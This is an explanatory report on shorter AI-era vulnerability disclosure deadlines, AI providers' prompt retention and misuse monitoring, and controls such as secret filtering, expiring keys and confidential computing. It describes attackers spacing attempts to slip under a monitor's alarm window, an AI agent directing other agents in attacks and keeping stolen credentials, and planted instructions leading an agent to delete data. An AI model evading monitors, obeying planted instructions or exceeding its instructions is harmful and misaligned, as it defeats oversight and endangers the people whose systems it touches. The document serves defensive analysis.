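Coordinated disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it only after the maker has had time to fix it. A deadline is meant to stop the maker from delaying the fix indefinitely. For years, 90 days was a common limit, and Anthropic used it for the flaws its own researchers found with Claude.

From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days before disclosing serious flaws and 45 days before disclosing others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons. AI can help developers write patches faster, and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Secrecy protects users less when attackers will soon find the flaw, and prolonging it leaves users unprepared.

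The second reason is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figure for how often other people find the same flaws. Anthropic marks findings as duplicates in the ledger when two of its own turn out to be the same flaw. The rise in duplicates from 2 in September to 1,670 in November therefore doesn't show that others are finding these flaws, although VulnCheck reads it that way. Findings that duplicate an issue already known elsewhere are marked "withdrawn", as are findings withdrawn for other reasons, and that category grew only from 245 to 419.

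Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for another 14 days, and flaws that are unusually hard to fix can get longer. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

Shorter deadlines leave less time for a secret to leak, but they can also make a flaw public before a patch exists. That risk is substantial, because most of the flaws reported by November had no known patch and maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of the reports. Anthropic is now giving maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that have passed the old 90-day limit, and will then publish them.

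The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds, not those its customers find with its models, so the hypothetical bank and its supplier would have to set their own deadline for the supplier's 12 flaws. Thirty days might be enough for a small fix, but not for a change that every bank using the software has to test.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

A patch also gives information to attackers, even if the maker publishes no description of the flaw.

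1. The attacker obtains the software from before and after the patch.
2. A comparison program lists the parts that changed. With open-source software, the public record of changes already shows the exact lines.
3. The attacker works out what the change prevents. If the new version rejects a name longer than 64 characters, for example, the old version probably mishandled longer names.
4. The attacker tries such an input on the old version and, if it fails in a useful way, develops it into an attack.

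AI models can speed up the third step. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic uses Claude to find these silent patches for its own counts. An attacker with a capable model could look for them too.

Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, down from 45 under its old policy. The delay gives users time to install the patch, but does little to protect them from someone who can compare the patched and unpatched versions. Suppose the invented bank's supplier releases a patch 20 days after receiving a report, and the bank needs another 25 days to test and install it. Anthropic would normally publish the details on day 50, after the bank has installed the patch. But from day 20 to day 45, anyone with both versions could work out the flaw and attack the bank.

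The supplier could reduce this gap by giving its customers the patch privately before the public release. Each customer could then make the same comparison and would in effect hold the secret.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that *h* organisations hold the details of a flaw for *t* months, and that each has a probability *p* of leaking them in any month. If all these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

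P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^(h × t)

The term in brackets is the chance that one holder keeps the secret for one month. Raising it to the power *h* × *t* gives the chance that every holder keeps it in every month, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one leaks it.

The results below assume a monthly risk of 0.1% for each holder. Nobody has measured the true figure, so the results illustrate how risk grows and are not forecasts for Glasswing. They use 12 holders, the number of organisations named at Glasswing's launch, and 150, roughly the number that joined in June.

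| Holders | Secret for 3 months | Secret for 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 150 | 36% | 14% |

A risk of leakage that is negligible for one organisation becomes serious when 150 hold the same secret. Shortening the period of secrecy from three months to one lowers the risk by more than half, which supports faster patching and shorter deadlines. The formula applies only to details that all the holders share. If each of the 150 partners holds details of only its own flaws, a leak at one doesn't expose the others.

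The assumption that holders leak independently is doubtful, because many use the same cloud companies and software suppliers. One intrusion can affect several holders at once, as the losses at Fireworks' customers suggest. For the same average risk, this makes it less likely that at least one leak occurs, but more likely that a leak involves several holders, as with the clustered passwords in the bank's traces.

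Holders also differ in how well they protect data. If 149 of the 150 each have a 0.1% chance of a leak each month and one has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one leak over three months is 45%, compared with 36% if all 150 had a 0.1% chance. Removing that one holder would reduce the risk about as much as removing 50 of the others. Anthropic's security requirements for new partners are therefore useful, though they can't eliminate the risk.

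Wider sharing can be worth the extra risk if it lets people defend themselves. Suppose 150 organisations run software with an unpatched flaw, and attackers have a 20% chance of finding it on their own within three months. If the organisations know nothing, all 150 stay vulnerable, so the expected number exposed to an informed attacker is 30. Telling all of them adds the 36% chance of a leak, which raises the probability that attackers learn of the flaw to about 49%. But if 80% of the organisations can switch off the affected feature, only 30 remain vulnerable, and the expected number exposed to an informed attacker falls to about 15.

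With these figures, sharing helps the group if at least 59% of its members can act on the warning, and does more harm than good if fewer can. A warning that includes a workaround is therefore much safer to share than a description of the flaw alone.

The calculation leaves out everyone who runs the software but isn't in the group. Their chance of facing an informed attacker rises from 20% to 49%, and they have no workaround. This supports the lawmakers' complaint about smaller organisations, so a group should publish a workaround if it can do so without revealing the flaw. For example, the invented bank's supplier could tell all its customers to switch off an optional type of transfer, but not explain why until the patch is ready.

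## How long AI providers keep prompts and who can read them

When an AI model finds a security flaw, its provider has a copy of the details for as long as it stores the prompts and answers. During that time, hackers can steal them, a court can demand them, and the provider's staff may be able to read them. Zero data retention removes most of this risk because the provider stores no prompts or answers after responding. But the provider can then check requests only one at a time, so it can miss some misuse that is visible only across many requests.

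### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them. The rule covers the Fable models, which are open to the public, and the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode companies' existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out. Companies could keep zero retention only by staying with older models.

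Anthropic says zero retention is unavailable in any workspace where one of these models can be used. The invented bank should therefore search for flaws in a separate workspace, so that its other work with Claude can continue under zero retention. On Microsoft's cloud, it would need a separate subscription.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automatic filter flags a conversation. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter, and eligible customers can ask for access logs of their own. Logging makes casual snooping risky for employees, but it does not stop a thief who gets in some other way.

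Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that attackers spread their work over many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Retention can also protect the customer. If someone steals the bank's API key, each of the thief's requests may look ordinary, but a month of traffic would show a sudden change in how the key is used.

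A simple example shows why the length of storage matters. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm when it sees 20 related attempts within its window, and an attacker needs 300 attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The attacker can safely make 19 attempts per window, so the attack takes about

300 ÷ 19 × length of the window

The attack takes about 16 days with a one-day window and almost 16 months with a 30-day window. These figures are simplified, because real monitoring has to link the attempts to each other, perhaps across several accounts.

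The example supports a long retention window, but not 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has argued only for "a meaningful period of time". Forrester observed that 30 days also matches a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release. That is weak evidence of a connection, because the order concerns models, not customers' prompts.

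### Why customers objected

Many companies accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. A bank that lets a new vendor store sensitive data may have to notify its customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some companies must also follow rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and reviewers at Anthropic lack the clearance that the companies' own staff have.

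*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic does not train on business data without permission, but the foundation would have had to trust that promise and trust that nobody would steal the questions during the 30-day retention period.

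Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that companies used to zero retention would dislike the policy, and that Anthropic could lose business if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

The rule may still affect a company that avoids these models. Forrester warned that any software vendor could switch to Fable 5 overnight, before its customers had assessed the change. If the invented bank's monitoring vendor used Fable 5 to summarise agent traces, the bank's code would be stored for 30 days even though the bank had never chosen that model.

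### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026 and began introducing it in phases on 22 September. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described it as looking for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, summarises the technical guide. For a customer with zero retention, the system works as follows.

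1. The customer sets up storage that it controls, at Amazon or Microsoft.
2. OpenAI's model answers a request, and a classifier checks that exchange on its own.
3. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner.
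4. OpenAI keeps an index entry that shows where the record is, but no copy of it.
5. Automated software examines related exchanges together.
6. If the software finds signs of misuse, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.
7. The customer investigates with its own records. It can choose to show some of them to OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

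If the customer also manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record.

This design stores much less than Anthropic's 30-day rule. If the invented bank sends 2,000 requests a month and the system selects 5% of them, the storage would hold about 100 exchanges at a time. However, these would probably include many of the most dangerous ones, because a classifier that looks for cyberattacks is likely to select requests to find exploitable flaws. Each exchange could also contain most of a session, since an agent resends its history with every request.

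Under the current terms in its guide to API data, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers if it first notifies those customers in writing. Under "Private Retention", it then stores the content encrypted on infrastructure it manages, and people may review it only if the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. A customer that cannot accept either needs a plan for moving its work to another model.

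### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own revision on 1 September. It designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, including eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. On 24 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system had entered public beta.

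1. The model answers a request, and the prompt and answer go to storage in the customer's own cloud account. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
2. The customer encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who may open them and logs each access.
3. An automated system analyses a rolling window of traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for example, and for signs that someone has stolen a credential.
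4. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the records and decides what to do. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the conversations.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the automated check and the data stays within its environment. Microsoft Foundry does not offer the system yet.

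Customers have to switch on customer-owned storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review separately, so people may still review the invented bank's records after it moves them into its own account. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

The bank may have another reason to adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic relaxes some cyber safeguards for security teams it has verified, but on Bedrock it does this only for customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

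### What changes when the customer stores the records

Software still has to read the prompts in both systems. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that promising that staff cannot see the data is weaker than promising that the company's systems cannot see it. When that article appeared, soon after the two plans became public, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

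*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali, describes ways to make such promises easier to check. Confidential computing uses hardware to shield data from whoever operates the machine, and remote attestation gives outsiders evidence of which program is running. One problem he lists is software updates. A customer satisfied with one version of the checking program still has to trust the next version or inspect it.

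Data stored in the customer's own account can still be stolen by someone who obtains credentials for it. Uber created the storage that held its drivers' licences, and Cursor issued the key to its bucket of traces, but thieves got into both with credentials they had taken from Fireworks. An automated check also needs credentials to read the customer's records, so the invented bank should find out which ones the check uses, what else they open and how quickly the bank can revoke them.

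The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention also moves the work of investigating alerts to the customer. An alert without the prompts can't show whether an employee was attacking a system or testing it with permission, so someone has to open the records. At the invented bank, the search for flaws could set off many alerts, and one caused by a stolen key might go unnoticed among them.

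A more basic objection is that alerting the customer is of little use if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI partly addresses this by receiving the category and severity itself. Anthropic's announcement says alerts go directly to the customer and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. Alerting only the customer may be a reasonable risk with large, vetted companies, because the culprit is more likely to be a thief with a stolen key, a single employee or an agent that exceeds its instructions than the company itself. It would be a poor arrangement for unvetted customers.

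### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic still keeps prompts for 30 days by default. During the rollout of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic says this arrangement is temporary and that it may change or withdraw it. The arrangement does not list the Mythos models, so the invented bank, which uses a restricted model, should still plan for retention of at least 30 days.

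The table compares arrangements for business customers. It leaves out legal holds and the exceptions for particular features.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | How long | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, default | With Anthropic; on Bedrock or Google Cloud, with the cloud company | At least 30 days | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag; on Bedrock, AWS may review them |
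| Anthropic's Fable models, temporary zero retention | No stored copy | Not stored after the answer | Nobody |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | In the customer's cloud storage | A rolling window, whose length the announcement does not give | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI | Up to 30 days in misuse logs | Reviewers, including outside moderation firms |
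| OpenAI, zero retention | No stored copy | Not stored after the answer | Nobody |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Selected exchanges in the customer's storage | 30 days | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted, with OpenAI | Normally up to 30 days | OpenAI's staff, only if the law requires |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure, zero retention | No stored copy on Microsoft's platform | Not stored after the answer | Nobody at Microsoft |
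| Mistral, zero retention | No stored copy | Only while the model produces the answer | Nobody |

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero retention usually applies only when a customer sends a request and gets an answer. Mistral's *Zero data retention* limits it to supported "stateless" calls, which don't need any data stored after the request is complete. Features that need to store data afterward aren't covered, even under the same account.

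OpenAI lists these exceptions in detail. The following data can remain when a customer has zero retention.

| What the customer uses | What OpenAI may still store |
|---|---|
| Uploaded files, document search indexes and fine-tuning jobs | The data, until the customer deletes it |
| Evaluation and batch jobs | The data, until the customer deletes it |
| Prompt caching | Encrypted key-value arrays, for up to 24 hours |
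| Background mode, which lets a program collect a long answer later | The response, for about 10 minutes |
| Spoken answers | The audio, for 1 hour |
| Images | Any image flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review |

Batch jobs are easy to overlook, as may have happened with Notion's transcripts at Fireworks. If the hypothetical bank tests a new model on 500 old agent traces through OpenAI's evaluation service, OpenAI keeps those traces until someone at the bank deletes them.

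When a customer deletes an object stored through OpenAI's older Assistants interface, OpenAI removes it from its servers 30 days later. If nobody deletes the object, OpenAI keeps it indefinitely.

Providers can also keep data about a prompt after the prompt itself is gone. OpenAI's misuse logs may contain metadata derived from what a customer sends, such as a classifier's results. Zero retention excludes "customer content" from those logs, but the terms do not clearly exclude classifier results. A record that a bank's requests repeatedly scored high for cyberattacks might suggest that the bank was working on several flaws, even though it would not reveal any of them. Glasswing's partners feared that sort of exposure when they asked for confidentiality.

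OpenAI also classifies some material, including support requests and the templates that specify the fields in a model's answer, as "system data", separate from customer content. The invented bank should avoid descriptive field names in these templates, because a name like "transfer_limit_bypass" would reveal something even if the answer were deleted immediately.

Zero retention doesn't affect copies outside the provider's systems. Microsoft warns Azure customers that they must manage their own application logs, traces, chat histories and search indexes separately. At the invented bank, Claude Code would still keep plain-text transcripts on developers' machines, and the monitoring vendor would keep receiving its traces.

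If a developer works from a personal account and lets Anthropic use the sessions to improve its models, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years. The stored data does not identify the developer, but removing the developer's name would not remove the bank's code.

### The New York Times preservation order

A court can override a provider's normal deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to train AI models. The newspaper wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for copies of its work and argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence by deleting chats.

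On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed from its systems within 30 days. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, almost none of whom were involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy promises, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

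OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data. This is evidence that zero retention protects customers better than a promise to delete, since a company can't hand over prompts it doesn't have.

The two sides later agreed to end the order, and the judge approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs had ended on 26 September, 136 days after the order began. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the newspaper had identified.

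After the preservation order ended, the court could still make OpenAI hand over other chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the decision in January 2026. The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order, which OpenAI had kept in the normal course of its business.

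Suppose the invented bank had been an ordinary API customer when the order began and had needed 90 days to patch a flaw. The order would have made the copy in OpenAI's misuse logs dangerous for all 90 days instead of the usual 30. The bank was not a party to the case and could have done little except patch the flaw faster.

Storing the records in the customer's account would change who receives such a demand. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained whether a court could obtain those records in a lawsuit against the provider, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. In the United States, however, a party to a lawsuit can subpoena documents from a company that is not involved. The invented bank would then at least know about the demand and could contest it. But anyone who sued the bank could also obtain the same 30 days of records.

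## Technical controls on what partners receive and can reach

An owner should first reduce the data it sends to a vendor, because the vendor can't leak what it never received, and then restrict access to the rest. Separate storage and separate encryption keys come next. Confidential computing and differential privacy take more work and would have stopped fewer of the recent thefts.

### Sending less

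The invented bank's monitoring vendor receives the text of every file the coding agent opens, although the vendor's job is to show which steps fail and how long they take. The bank could send only tool names, timings and error codes, and keep the file text on its own machines.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, measured how removing information from job traces affects fault detection. They ran simulated data-processing jobs for made-up customers, introduced faults, and gave a diagnostic program several versions of each trace. From counts, settings and error reports alone, the program detected 115 of 120 structural faults, such as incomplete scans. It detected none of the 60 faults in which a job handled the wrong customer's records, because it could not compare the records with the request.

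Two other versions kept that comparison without naming the customer. One stated only whether the records belonged to the requested customer. The other replaced each customer's identifiers with a pseudonym that stayed the same throughout a run. With either version, the jobs gave correct output in all 210 faulty cases after the program acted, and software that searched for known identifiers matched none of the customers. A second diagnostic program succeeded in all 42 cases with pseudonyms but only 39 with the statements about ownership, so the bank should test a reduced trace with the vendor's actual software.

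Numbers can still identify a customer. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could pick out the right customer from the row count alone in 97 of 240 runs.

Some tools send data to their developers by default. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes an open-source security agent that sends its developers a log of every session, including tool outputs, unless the user opts out. The developers collected 230,935 logs in 14 months and offer parts of the collection to partner organisations and customers. If someone at the bank tried this agent on the payment software without changing the setting, the flaws it found would go to a company that is not listed in the bank's inventory.

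The bank has to share the code it wants a model to examine, but it can leave configuration files and version history out of the agent's copy. Version history often contains passwords that developers have deleted from the current files. Without the configuration files, the agent would miss flaws in the configuration.

### Removing secrets when the record is made

It is best to remove secrets from a trace before it leaves the developer's machine. A later scan can clean only the copies the bank can still reach, and someone may steal the secrets before the scan runs. Cursor extended its secret scanning to more internal data sources after the attacker had already used credentials in its old traces to get in.

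Keeping the secret out of the model's context is better still. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe a vault made by their company, Corvic. The agent names the service, and a separate program adds the key to the outgoing request. The vault passed all 16 of their security checks. For example, they found no key in the files and environment variables they searched, or in requests to other addresses.

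This was a small test by the vendor. An agent can also misuse a key it can't see. If the key allows deletion, a planted instruction can still lead the agent to delete data. On the vendor's own risk scale, the vault reduced the danger from keys with excessive rights only from 20 to 15 out of 25. The vault also wouldn't remove the database password from the file the bank's agent reads. The bank would have to replace that password with a reference that the payment software looks up when it starts.

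A filter has to catch whatever remains. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several filters on 57 secrets from real code, and *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) used 194 credentials from live web applications.

| Tool | Test set | Share of secrets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks, a pattern scanner | Real code | 54% |
| git-secrets, a pattern scanner | Real code | 36% |
| SpectralOps, a commercial scanner | Real code | 21% |
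| Argus, a group of AI agents that also read the surrounding code | Real code | 5% |
| JSluice, which analyses the structure of code | Web applications | 68% |
| SecretSifter, from the researchers who ran the test | Web applications | 22% |

The figures for real code may be too favourable. Wang and colleagues chose their examples from the results of another pattern scanner, TruffleHog, so secrets that fit no known pattern are probably rare among them. Argus also relied on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a bank that used it in this way would send its secrets to a provider in order to find them.

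Whether a pattern scanner detects a secret depends on both the secret and the text around it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) found that one scanner detected at least 99.7% of test credentials in ten ordinary contexts, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. The first attempted fix made two rules fail on a case they had previously handled correctly.

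Filters can also miss secrets in agent traces. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), existing detectors don't cover secrets in plain-language instructions or in printed output that goes back to the model. Traces can also contain encrypted blocks of a model's reasoning, which a filter can't read. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering 62 different API keys from such blocks in published traces, so the bank should remove the blocks before sharing any traces.

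Unlike a general scanner, the bank can work from a list of its own secrets. A program on the developer's machine can replace every exact match for a current password or key on the list, including common encoded forms, whatever the surrounding punctuation. The list needs strong protection, and a pattern filter is still useful for secrets that aren't on it, such as a supplier's key pasted into a ticket, because the program will miss them.

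The earlier calculation for the invented bank assumed a filter that let a working secret through in one trace out of 10,000. If one trace in 100 contains a secret, the filter can miss at most 1% of them to meet that rate, and none of the tools in the table did that well. With a 5% miss rate, there would be about a 63% chance that a month's 2,000 traces still included at least one working secret after filtering.

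Filters also remove harmless text. Wang and colleagues checked 2,000 TruffleHog alerts and found that fewer than 3.4% were genuine. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), 93% of the items that a redaction system marked as phone numbers were not personal data. Source code also contains many numbers, and a trace missing half of them is of little use to an engineer.

Redacting names and identifiers can remove a lot of useful information and still fail to hide who the customer is. After Xu and colleagues removed identifiers by pattern matching, a diagnostic program succeeded in only 140 of 210 faulty cases, yet an attacker could still single out the customer in 225 of 240 traces, often from an encoded email address. Microsoft's redaction tool Presidio, with default settings, left the customer's identity exposed in 235 of the 240. Consistent pseudonyms worked much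 better in this test, but the researchers had designed them for the same types of identifier that the attack looked for.

### Keys that expire and open one store

A permanent key works until somebody revokes it, which may never happen. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by the security company GitGuardian, reports that more than 64% of a set of leaked secrets that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Permanent keys are common in agent tools. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access.

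The invented bank could give its monitoring vendor temporary access instead.

1. The vendor's program proves its identity to the bank's cloud account with a signed token.
2. The account issues a key that expires after an hour.
3. The key can read one folder, containing that day's traces, and nothing else.
4. The storage service refuses the key if the request comes from outside the vendor's network.

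Expiry makes a key useless to someone who finds it later in a log or backup, but it does less against a thief who acts quickly. If the bank's 24,000 traces from one year average 1 MB each, a thief with a connection of 1 gigabit per second can copy them all in a little over three minutes. A key to one day's folder would expose only about 66 traces, so restricting what the key opens matters more here than making it expire sooner.

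The network restriction stops a thief from using a stolen key from outside the permitted network. After the attack, Cursor extended such restrictions across its service providers where possible. These restrictions don't stop an intruder working from the vendor's own machines, as in the second Fireworks break-in. The bank therefore needs a way to cut off the vendor completely, and should practise using it.

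The vendor has to support temporary keys, and jobs will sometimes fail because a key expires halfway through or the vendor's network addresses change. If the vendor shares its addresses with other customers of a cloud company, the network restriction is also weaker, because traffic from those customers can pass it too.

### Separate storage, encryption keys and deletion

Giving each partner its own storage limits the damage from one stolen credential, as Uber's separate area did. The bank should keep details of the supplier's 12 flaws in a different store from the monitoring vendor's traces, with a separate search index for each if it uses one. This means more accounts to manage, and it won't limit the damage if one administrator's credential opens all the stores. The bank therefore needs to check who can access more than one store before relying on the separation.

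Each store can also have its own encryption key. The storage service encrypts a file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that the customer controls. To read the file, the service must send a request to the key system to decrypt the data key, and the key system can log that request. If the customer disables the master key, the service can no longer decrypt the file or any encrypted backup of it.

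A customer-managed key protects against someone who copies the encrypted files without permission to use the master key. It usually doesn't stop a thief with a valid credential, because the service decrypts files for anyone whose credential allows it. It also creates a new risk for the customer, who loses the data if the master key is lost. For that reason, Amazon's key service waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a key, and the customer can cancel the deletion before then.

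Deletion has to include backups. If the monitoring vendor deletes traces after 30 days but keeps each backup for 90, the last copy can survive for 120 days. Some storage services also keep old versions of a file after a user deletes it. Destroying the encryption key makes all these copies unreadable at once, if the bank's data has its own key. Destroying the key has no effect on a decrypted copy exported for an evaluation.

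### Confidential computing

A model server has to decrypt a prompt to process it. Without confidential computing, whoever controls the machine may then be able to read the prompt in memory. The sequence below draws on *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026).

1. The processor starts a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the hardware with others. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never has. The GPU encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs.
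2. The hardware computes a hash of the software loaded at the start and signs a report containing it. Anyone can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU signs a report of its own. This process is called attestation.
3. The bank's key server checks that the chips are genuine and up to date, and that the hash matches a program the bank has approved.
4. If the reports pass, the key server sends the data key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.
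5. The program decrypts the bank's code, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

Neither the operator's administrators nor an intruder who has taken over their software should then be able to read the prompt. The approved program can still write prompts to a log or send them elsewhere, so the bank has to know what the program does as well as check its hash.

The performance overhead of confidential computing on AI chips depends heavily on the software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) report quite different results on the same type of GPU.

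| GPU and source | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, Chrapek and colleagues | 4% to 8% less output per second |
| Nvidia H100, 2026 benchmark | 18% to 21% less output per second; responses take about 21% to 30% longer |
| Nvidia B200 with tuned software, Asad and Grunseid | 1% to 3% less output per second |
| Nvidia B200 with standard software, Asad and Grunseid | 30% to 40% less output per second |
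| Eight Nvidia B200s in training, Asad and Grunseid | Training steps take about 10% to 13% longer |

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown to the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test, a step with 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode, but only 4% longer when the commands were combined into one. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they compared both modes on the same machine. They found no measurable slowdown with prompts of about 32,000 tokens, which suggests that confidential mode would slow a coding agent with long prompts only slightly.

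The protection is in more doubt than its speed. In October, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail, weeks after two similar ones. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, costing less than $1,000, that monitors traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. By looking for repeats, the researchers recovered a key that let them sign false attestation reports for Intel machines. They also passed Nvidia's check with a report from a different computer. Intel told them that a software update can't change the encryption on existing processors.

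In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost of parts to $159 for a device that blocks selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The device takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed, which makes it harder to notice. On Intel machines, the researchers could use it to expose a protected virtual machine's memory or make a malicious virtual machine pass attestation. A rogue technician, someone who handles the server during delivery, or a government that compels access could install such a device.

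Attacks on AMD processors in 2026 needed no physical access at all: *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), XCA's *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL*.

| Published | Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | Physical access | False reports for Intel machines; secret keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| May 2026 | *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | Control of outdated firmware on a first-generation chip | The secret from which an AMD chip derives its report-signing keys |
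| September 2026 | DDRop | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Memory contents and false reports on Intel machines; interference with AMD virtual machines |
| September 2026 | Mior | Control of the host's software | Memory contents or false reports on AMD machines |
| November 2026 | SKYFALL | Privileged software on the host | Data from AMD virtual machines |

Attestation can also fail without a broken chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a customer checked a genuine server, but the connection went to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

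Intel and AMD consider physical attacks on memory out of scope, so the customer has to trust whoever guards the building. Sakurai proposes that organisations sign certificates for their own processors, which would let a customer check who manages a machine. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. It would expose an attacker who passes off a computer at home as part of a guarded data centre, but not an employee who attacks a machine inside the data centre.

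Confidential computing is still useful against other tenants and curious administrators, especially with an overhead of 1% to 3%. The hypothetical bank shouldn't rely on it alone to keep details of 40 unpatched flaws secret from the cloud company, or from a government that can compel its cooperation.

### Differential privacy for training

Encryption doesn't stop a trained model from repeating its examples, but differential privacy can make this much less likely. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

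P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values mean stronger privacy. In practice, the training program limits each example's influence on the weights, then adds random noise to each update.

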